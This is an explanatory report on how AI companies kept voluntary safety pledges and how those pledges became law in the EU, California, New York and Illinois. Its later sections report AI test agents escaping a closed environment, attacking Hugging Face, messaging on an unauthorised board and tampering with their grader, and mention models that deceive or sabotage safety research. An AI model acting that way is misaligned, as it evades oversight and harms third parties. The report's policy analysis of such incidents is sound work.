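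The pledge's main testing method was red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find out how it fails or how it could help someone do harm. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) points out that many AI companies were doing this before they signed. The pledge added that companies would bring in outside experts and pay particular attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks, and to whether a model could copy itself.

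The July commitments applied only to future models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. They did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best, so that the commitments would also cover new models from companies behind the frontier.

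The commitments had no deadlines, and nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept them.

### What the signatories could show

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories on their public documents. Two of the researchers separately judged every company on each of the 30 indicators and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%). The team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. If two people who have studied the text disagree about one case in four, a company can easily believe it has complied when an outsider thinks it hasn't.

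The average score was about 52%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Making AI-generated audio and images identifiable | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
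| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

The 17% average for model weights depends on how Palantir is scored. The study's text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, but its detailed table gives Palantir full marks. With those marks, the average would be 23%, still the lowest of the eight.

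The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%, or 43% without Palantir's disputed marks. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices already fit the commitments better.

Inflection signed in July and scored 37%, which would have been ordinary in the September group. The other six July signatories averaged 74%. All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, and were the large developers the commitments had been written for. Some later signatories did little model development, so a promise to guard model weights was less relevant to them.

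### When silence is a breach

A company may have scored zero only because it published nothing, so a zero suggests a broken promise only if a company that had kept its promise would have said so.

Companies have some reason to keep quiet about how they protect model weights, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to score 67%, so companies could safely disclose some details.

A company that rewards people for reporting flaws has reason to publicize the reward, because a secret one would attract no reports. Eight companies scored zero on this measure, so most of them probably had no such scheme for their AI systems.

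The companies promised to report publicly, so failing to publish can itself break the commitment. Only five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations that satisfied Wang and colleagues. A company without one could still argue that its model was outside the commitments' scope, or that publishing the results would be irresponsible, which the text allowed as a reason to withhold them.

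High scores can also be weak evidence that a company kept its pledge. Fourteen companies got full marks for making AI-generated audio and images identifiable, but many of them had no models that produced either. The eight companies that did have such models averaged 84%.

One year after the first signatures, Transformer's article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* also found thin compliance. It reported that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded problems with its models, and that the schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, thought even a scheme with such gaps "arguably complies" because the promise was so vague. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment. OpenAI may have widened its scheme by then, or the researchers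 may have accepted less than Stein-Perlman would have.

Microsoft and Meta also appeared not to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments named this risk. Meta told Transformer that it tested for autonomous cyber abilities, which might be an early sign of the same danger. OpenAI staff had one week for internal safety tests of GPT-4o. According to a whistleblower, the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A rushed test could still count as red-teaming under the commitments, which set no minimum time for testing.

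At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access by late April 2024.

Nobody has shown that the White House commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues measured each company only once, so they could not compare its conduct before and after signing, which King and Lenox did for chemical plants. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company that wants to sell a model has to tell customers that anyway.

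### The Seoul deadline

In the Seoul commitments, each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, which outsiders could check. Under the text archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and describe what the company would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

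The companies set their own thresholds and judged for themselves whether a model had crossed them. They had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in these judgements. They could revise their approach if they published the changes and their reasons.

Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, and four more (01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia) joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how many had published a framework.

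| Signatories | Soon after the February 2025 deadline | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | 11 | 12 |
| Published only a related document | 2 | 2 |
| Published neither | 7 | 6 |

Ten of the original sixteen had a framework soon after the deadline, although xAI's was only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had no framework addressing severe risks. Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its own devices. During 2025 Nvidia published a framework and xAI finished its draft. In December METR still listed six companies as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu.

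At least two of these six had still not published a framework by June 2026, more than a year after the deadline. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers, found none from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). The promise required no new safety measure, only a document saying what the company would do.

Missing the deadline had few consequences for them. Mistral received the lowest overall grade in the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the institute's method penalised companies whose model weights anyone can download, since their customers add their own safeguards. That may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but the Seoul commitments made no exception for such companies, and Meta, which had also released open models, published a framework. Mistral may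 have an unpublished framework, because it has signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires companies to give one to regulators.

Signing at Seoul is also a poor guide to how a company behaves in general. In the institute's index, xAI and Mistral signed but failed overall, while Alibaba, which didn't sign, scored higher than either. The top four developers had all signed, but they also had the most staff and public attention. This seems similar to the difference between early and late signatories in Washington.

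### The Chinese signatories

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and Minimax, joined later. None of the three had published a framework by December 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* made the same point earlier that year but added that compliance was patchy worldwide. Three of the six companies without any document were from outside China.

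Chinese developers have also made AI Safety Commitments at home. The Carnegie Endowment found that these closely resemble the Seoul commitments and include pledges to red-team models for severe threats and to be open about the models' abilities and limits. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known abroad, was missing from a second round of commitments. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which had not signed at Seoul, worked with the consultancy Concordia AI to publish a detailed framework for managing frontier risks.

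A Chinese company may see less point in a voluntary framework if it expects the government to tell it what to do. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and one called leaving everything to the government "complete passivity". But Z.ai answered the institute's survey, unlike Mistral and xAI. Its chief executive also signed an open letter supporting a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. Supporting a ban that nobody has enacted requires little of a chief executive, whereas a framework would let outsiders hold his company to its commitments.

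### Frameworks too vague to check

Even a published framework may commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds, measures and responds to risks, and who makes the decisions.

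Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria require much more than the Seoul text did, so a median of 18% doesn't mean that companies broke 82% of their promises. Stelling and colleagues looked only at what each framework contained, not at whether the company followed it or whether the promised measures were any good.

The standard was demanding, but companies could have come much closer to it by copying each other. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest on decision-making and oversight, where such a company would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. This category includes internal audits and a senior officer responsible for risk, which banks and airlines have long had. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's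 described a senior risk role in any detail.

Many of the promises were too vague for anyone to check. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a step or would act "as appropriate", even when the step was to pause development. If a company promises to stop training when a model lets untrained volunteers complete a dangerous laboratory task twice as often as before, an inspector can run the test and determine whether the company kept its promise. But a company that promises appropriate action when risks become severe can continue after almost any test result and still say that it complied.

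All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Unless a company states that level of risk, as a number or at least in a clear description, outsiders cannot tell whether its thresholds are set correctly.

The index's reviewers found similar weaknesses a year or so later. They found no procedure at xAI that linked a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model, although the Seoul commitments had asked for one. OpenAI's leadership could overrule the company's safety advisory group. The reviewers couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that executives wanted. These findings are not fully independent of SaferAI's, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used some of its evidence.

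Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments in later versions without a clear justification. This is probably the clearest breach of the Seoul terms in the study, because the signatories had promised to give reasons for such changes and anyone can find the changes by comparing the versions.

Newer promises have gaps as well. Meta promised in its revised framework to publish a specification of how each frontier model should behave, but in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute found none for Muse Spark, which Meta had released that April. OpenAI told the institute that no written rule required it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, had agreed to share information about threats and dangerous abilities with one another. In February 2026 the forum said they had done so but did not say which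 companies had shared what.

### Dropping the promise to pause

A pause sets a frontier developer back more than any other precaution it can promise, because rivals can keep working while it waits. According to the Future of Life Institute, by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made a pause conditional on what competitors did.

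Anthropic's case drew the most attention because its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had been the model for many others. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy still requires the company to publish risk reports and plans for improving safety, and the institute's reviewers credited it for promising outside audits.

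A reasonable argument supports the new condition. Suppose three developers are 10, 11 and 12 months away from a dangerous ability. If the first one stops, the ability arrives only a month later, and the developer that takes the lead may be less careful. If the first is instead a year ahead of the others, pausing gives it a year to work on safeguards. A developer that wants to reduce the danger might therefore pause only when it has a long lead.

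But under this condition, the promise has no effect in a close race, which is when competition puts the most pressure on developers to cut corners. A company in second or third place has no lead, so the promise would never require it to pause. If every developer adopted the same condition and the race stayed close, none would have to pause. The company also decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

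In the race model by Han and colleagues, successful developers were careful only with rivals that had also committed to safety, so a rival gained something by committing. A condition like this might be more useful than Anthropic's, which reportedly depends on the size of its lead, so a competitor cannot bring about a pause by promising to be careful too.

Critics object that a promise means little if a company rewrites it when it becomes inconvenient. The index's reviewers called the changes at the four companies a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse its revision. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Any bias would affect the grades more than the finding that the companies changed the text. The reviewers' claim that the changes undermined safety frameworks across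 the industry is harder to judge, since most of those frameworks were already weak.

Anthropic's change of approach is also in some tension with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model with unacceptable risks, which had no exception for a company whose rivals were close behind. Anthropic could answer that the same text lets companies change their approach if they explain why. On that reading, a company can abandon the central promise and still comply, as long as it announces the change.

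Stelling and colleagues saw a further danger in frameworks that measure risk against what competitors are already doing. If one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, a second can say that its own release adds little to the risk, and a third can then cite both to justify its own. Each release seems to make little difference, but standards fall across the industry. Cotton mills reopened their night shifts on similar reasoning, because a neighbouring mill had never closed its own.

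### The Pentagon and the limits on Claude

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a government contract in 2026 because it refused to drop the limits it had placed on the use of its model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the model without restrictions, but Anthropic was worried about autonomous weapons and surveillance inside the United States.

These limits were Anthropic's own policy. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul ones banned military use, so a rival that accepted the Pentagon's terms would not have broken either agreement. The dispute is still useful evidence of how the government can affect safety precautions as a customer. Anthropic lost business because it would not give up a precaution, whereas in DNA synthesis the government used its purchasing power to reward suppliers that took one.

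OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic itself had each banned military applications, but they gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026 and joined xAI and Mistral in looking for defence partners. This gave the Pentagon other companies to turn to, which made Anthropic's refusal less effective and more costly. But the shift began well before the dispute, so it doesn't show that rivals changed their policies to take Anthropic's place.

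Anthropic's limits were also hard to apply in practice, because a supplier that can't see how a customer uses its system has to rely on the customer's account. The public, in turn, has to rely on the supplier's. The American military used AI to select targets in its campaign against Iran, and reporters asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether Claude had been used in a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

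In the same year, Anthropic kept a restriction even though it lost a contract as a result, and gave up a pledge that might have made it fall behind its competitors. One company's choices can't establish a rule, but they fit the theory that firms keep promises more readily when they stand to lose only a limited amount by doing so.

### The pledges after the change of administration

The White House commitments formally survived Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025, but the Biden White House, which had said it would "continue to remind" the companies of their responsibilities, was no longer there to do so. The new administration had no stake in whether companies kept pledges made to its predecessor.

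Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence three weeks before the inauguration, so their scores cannot show whether compliance fell afterwards. The Seoul list is more helpful because its deadline came three weeks after the inauguration. Most of the original signatories met that deadline or came close, and Nvidia published its framework later that year. Companies evidently kept producing documents after losing the White House as a sponsor.

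The retreat from pause pledges came later, and the change of government is only one possible cause. Competition had also intensified, and models were closer to the thresholds at which a pause would have started to hurt developers. The new administration did not oppose all restrictions. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The order used export-control powers and was unrelated to the voluntary commitments.

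Europe and several American states have since passed laws on some of the issues in the White House commitments. The commitments were to last only until such laws were in place, so a company could argue that parts of its 2023 promise have expired. These laws may also explain why frameworks have grown longer while pause pledges have weakened. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller versions of their frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached.

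## How AI pledges became law in the European Union and American states

Some of the promises that AI developers made in 2023 and 2024 are now legal duties. The European Union's AI Act sets out what developers must do and lets them show compliance by following a voluntary code. California instead requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. This difference affects whether a company can escape a duty by rewording its promises.

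### How the European code works

The AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. A provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. According to *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* in The Brussels Times, providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model.

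These duties are broad, so a company that must address the risk of losing control of a model will want to know which tests and safeguards are enough. Independent experts therefore drafted a code of practice, which came out on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for the few with the most advanced models.

A provider that signs the code follows its measures and can cite them as evidence that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A provider that doesn't sign has the same duties but must demonstrate compliance another way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers can sign at any time, and the code will serve until European technical standards take effect.

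Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Denmark's carbon tax scheme similarly rewarded firms for joining but left the tax in place for the rest. Bertuzzi reported that the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The benefits put pressure on companies to sign, but refusing is not itself an offence.

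The code covers matters that companies had largely left out of their own frameworks. When Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks, the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Under the code, a provider must assign people to oversee risk, manage it, support and monitor that work, and check that it is effective. The provider must describe these roles in its framework and give the people in them enough staff, money, information and computing power.

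But parts of the code are vague too. Providers must promote a "healthy risk culture", which an inspector would find hard to measure. In October 2026, 15 months after the code came out, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this one commitment, which includes a checklist.

### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

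Euronews counted about 26 early signatories in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's September 2026 list had 21 companies that had signed the whole code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, so the shorter list does not mean the large developers withdrew. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on it.

Meta is the best-known holdout. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026, so it has to show the Commission in other ways that it complies with the Act. It has continued to publish and expand its own safety framework.

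xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the rules would harm innovation and that the copyright terms were an overreach. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

xAI has also fought disclosure rules in the United States. According to Simpson, it sued in late 2025 (*xAI v. Bonta*) to block a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. In April 2026 it sued over Colorado's AI Act. A court refused to suspend the California law, and MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported that the state asked an appeals court in July to uphold that decision. California argues that the law regulates only commercial speech. If xAI wins, other companies might try xAI's argument against laws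 that require them to publish safety frameworks.

xAI's lawsuits suggest that its objection to the rest of the code was sincere. They don't show that it takes the safety chapter seriously, and its failing grade from the Future of Life Institute gives some reason for doubt.

### The Commission's first requests

The rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine for providers of these models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the same maximum for breaking the Act's labelling rules.

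The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers.

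The other set went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. If a provider's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate its model directly.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, how they had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

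None of these requests was a penalty or a finding that a company had broken the law. In an open letter, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged European leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depended on what companies declared about themselves, and proposed that the EU learn to verify companies' claims about test results and computing power use.

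Four months is too short to judge the enforcement. Most American firms also obeyed the industrial codes of 1933 at first, until they learned that violators were rarely punished.

### California turns a framework into a duty

California first considered stricter rules in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from using or releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and would have created a state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the next bill, he agreed that the state needed safety rules but wanted them based on evidence of how AI systems were developing.

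The next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the first American law to regulate frontier developers. It requires developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The framework must also cover models that a company uses only internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and may not make misleading claims about their compliance.

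Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. Before SB 53, a developer that skipped the test broke only its own policy. Now the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that never promised the test, or removed the promise before releasing the model, has not broken this part of the law.

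The fine is small for these companies. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, so a single fine would rarely outweigh the benefit of releasing an important model on time. One release could involve several violations, however, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as one.

### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect, and centered on this lack of clarity. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework. The group said the framework required special safeguards for models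 rated "high", in case they deceived people or sabotaged safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for extended periods. It said it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on tests and the judgment of its internal experts. It admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

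The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project also doubted the factual claim, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led public benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

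To win a case like this, the state would have to prove what the company's promise meant and what its model could do. The company wrote the promise and ran the tests on the model. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny that he was investigating.

### Lawsuits under older laws

California's attorney general did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over a different matter. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies and misleading the public about how closely it supervised its tests. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all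 of these incidents were cyberattacks.

The state based the suit on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on SB 53. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. That is far less than the maximum fine under SB 53, but the state also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from any misconduct. Such an order would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size than either fine.

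In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports on the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Four advocacy groups filed a similar suit the same month (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The defendants include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. If either case succeeds, it will show that a developer can face legal consequences over its safety practices even without an AI-specific law. SB 53 would then be less of a change than it seems, but companies would have another reason to be careful about what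 they promise in public.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the law would require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. California generally allows 15 days. New York's maximum fine for repeat offenders, $3 million, is also higher than California's.

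Illinois goes further on verification. Its law, SB 315, requires annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have checked which tests the company ran and how its staff had understood the framework before the release. But an auditor will struggle to fail a company whose framework is vague, and outside certification did not measurably improve the results of Responsible Care.

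### Whether the laws reached the holdouts

European law now covers some companies that ignored or only partly kept earlier promises. Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline, must give the AI Office a framework because it signed the European code. That lets a regulator check Mistral's plans, although the public still can't. Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the Act.

The rules on labelling AI-generated content reached many more companies than the earlier pledge. Sixteen companies promised the White House that they would make AI-generated audio and images identifiable. By the time labelling became compulsory in Europe in August 2026, more than 180 organisations had signed a separate European code on how to do it. Many are not the kind of AI developer the White House had in mind, and signing doesn't prove that they label anything. But they would hardly have joined a pledge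 among a few American companies.

A mandate can have holdouts too. A year after the duty to publish training summaries began, at least 30 companies had neither published one nor explained why not. Some may have had an excuse, because companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025. SB 53 exempts frontier developers below its revenue threshold from publishing a safety framework, however capable their models are, but they must still publish reports on new models and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

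Companies already bound by rules have reason to want wider or stricter ones. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but said in August 2026 that the law should go further (Fortune, 2026). One expert told the magazine that stricter rules could protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors, and that asking for them could help its image after the Hugging Face attack. The cotton mills and the DNA companies also came to favour compulsory rules after taking on costs that their rivals avoided.

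### What legal force does to the wording

SB 53 gives a developer a reason to promise less. Suppose a company wants to promise outside tests before every release but expects to skip them for one release in five, when a competitor is about to overtake it. With a fine of $1 million, the promise has an expected cost of $200,000 per release. If skipping the tests is worth $5 million each time, the company will still skip them, but it can avoid the fine at no cost by adding the words "where appropriate" to its promise. A weak penalty can therefore make promises vaguer without changing what companies do.

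There is some evidence that companies' promises have weakened, but not that the law caused this. Stelling and colleagues found vague wording and unexplained retreats before SB 53 took effect. Companies may have been preparing for the law, but they had written vague promises before any law gave those promises legal force. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing is consistent with SB 53 prompting the retreat, but competition would have given Anthropic a reason to retreat even without the law.

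The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is closer to what the theory predicts. When OpenAI was accused of breaking a binding promise, it defended a narrow reading of its own text. It had published that reading with the model, before the accusation, so the reading was not simply an excuse invented afterwards. But it removed a safeguard that some outsiders thought the company had promised.

Leading developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. But a longer framework is not necessarily stronger, because a company that must publish one has reason to describe its procedures at length while avoiding commitments that would be expensive to keep.

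Researchers could test this by scoring the current frameworks against the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used in 2025. If legal force makes companies cautious, scores should rise for describing procedures and fall for firm commitments to act. Comparing these companies with developers below the revenue threshold, which SB 53 does not require to have a framework, would help separate the law's effect from that of competition. However, those developers also differ in size and may be subject to European law.

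This tactic is less effective under the European design. A provider that deletes a safeguard from its framework still has to meet the Act's duties, and a signatory still has to follow the code. California enforces whatever the company wrote, so the company can reduce its duties by editing the text. Most of the leading developers are subject to both laws, which may limit how far they can weaken a framework. But a company could give European regulators a detailed version and publish a less detailed one for everyone else.

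### Doing no more than the law requires

It is harder to tell whether companies now treat the legal minimum as enough. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described that minimum as very low in California, where a company mostly has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it. The frameworks were also weak on the risk of losing control of a model, the danger behind the 2026 incidents. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly answered that risk with open research directions instead of specific safeguards, and California can't fine a company for omitting a safeguard it never promised.

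After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI not only reported an incident to the authorities but also published technical details and let outsiders investigate. But the state alleges in its complaint that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Both accounts come from parties to a lawsuit, and a company under investigation has reasons both to appear open and to withhold information that might be used against it.

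### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government could override the state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of pre-emption then tried to add it to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left pre-emption out of the final defence bill.

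President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to block state AI laws, partly by having the Justice Department challenge them in court. The order could not repeal the laws by itself. California's truck rules were easier to challenge than state AI laws because federal law already barred states from setting emissions standards without a waiver. Congress has not similarly barred states from regulating frontier AI.

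In September 2026 a bipartisan group of state attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Several bipartisan bills would require independent audits, incident reports or evaluations before release, but none had become law as of late November. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Their victory probably makes it harder to pass a law that only cancels state rules. A federal law that replaced state rules with national requirements may be more likely, and its effect would depend on whether it also removed duties that the states had imposed.

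## The 2026 calls to slow AI development, competition law and the White House Accord

In September 2026, while Congress and the states argued over who should regulate AI, the heads of several AI companies said the industry should slow down together. A joint slowdown might relieve the competitive pressure that had made pause pledges hard to keep. But it looks like a deal between rivals to produce less, which American competition law usually forbids. Later that month, six companies signed a more modest agreement with President Trump about internal controls and audits.

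### The Hugging Face attack and Amodei's proposal

In July, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to the legal problems of slowing AI development, reports that about 95% of the agents ran an unreleased research model. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system grading them. OpenAI then paused some training and slowed other development work.

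Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the attack as a reason to slow AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. His other reason was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, so models were improving faster than safety research. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to 12 months, more capable agents that misbehaved in the same way could take over large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to test and safeguard each model, but did not ask them to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

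Amodei proposed starting with inspection. Each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its systems, much like an employee has, so they could report incidents and check whether the developer followed its own safety practices. Federal supervisors already work inside large American banks in this way.

Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advanced. For example, a model that could break into software by itself might have to pass tests before its developer trained it further. Companies might also limit the computing power for training, or how far they let AI improve AI. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with other governments, including China's. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of ambition for these talks, from a ban on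 AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that the industry should pace itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces his promise that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, a commitment Anthropic had made unilaterally. Elon Musk of xAI (also called SpaceXAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal too, but the commitment on evaluators came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the proposal that day, but he later signed the White House agreement, which covers controls and audits, not the pace of development.

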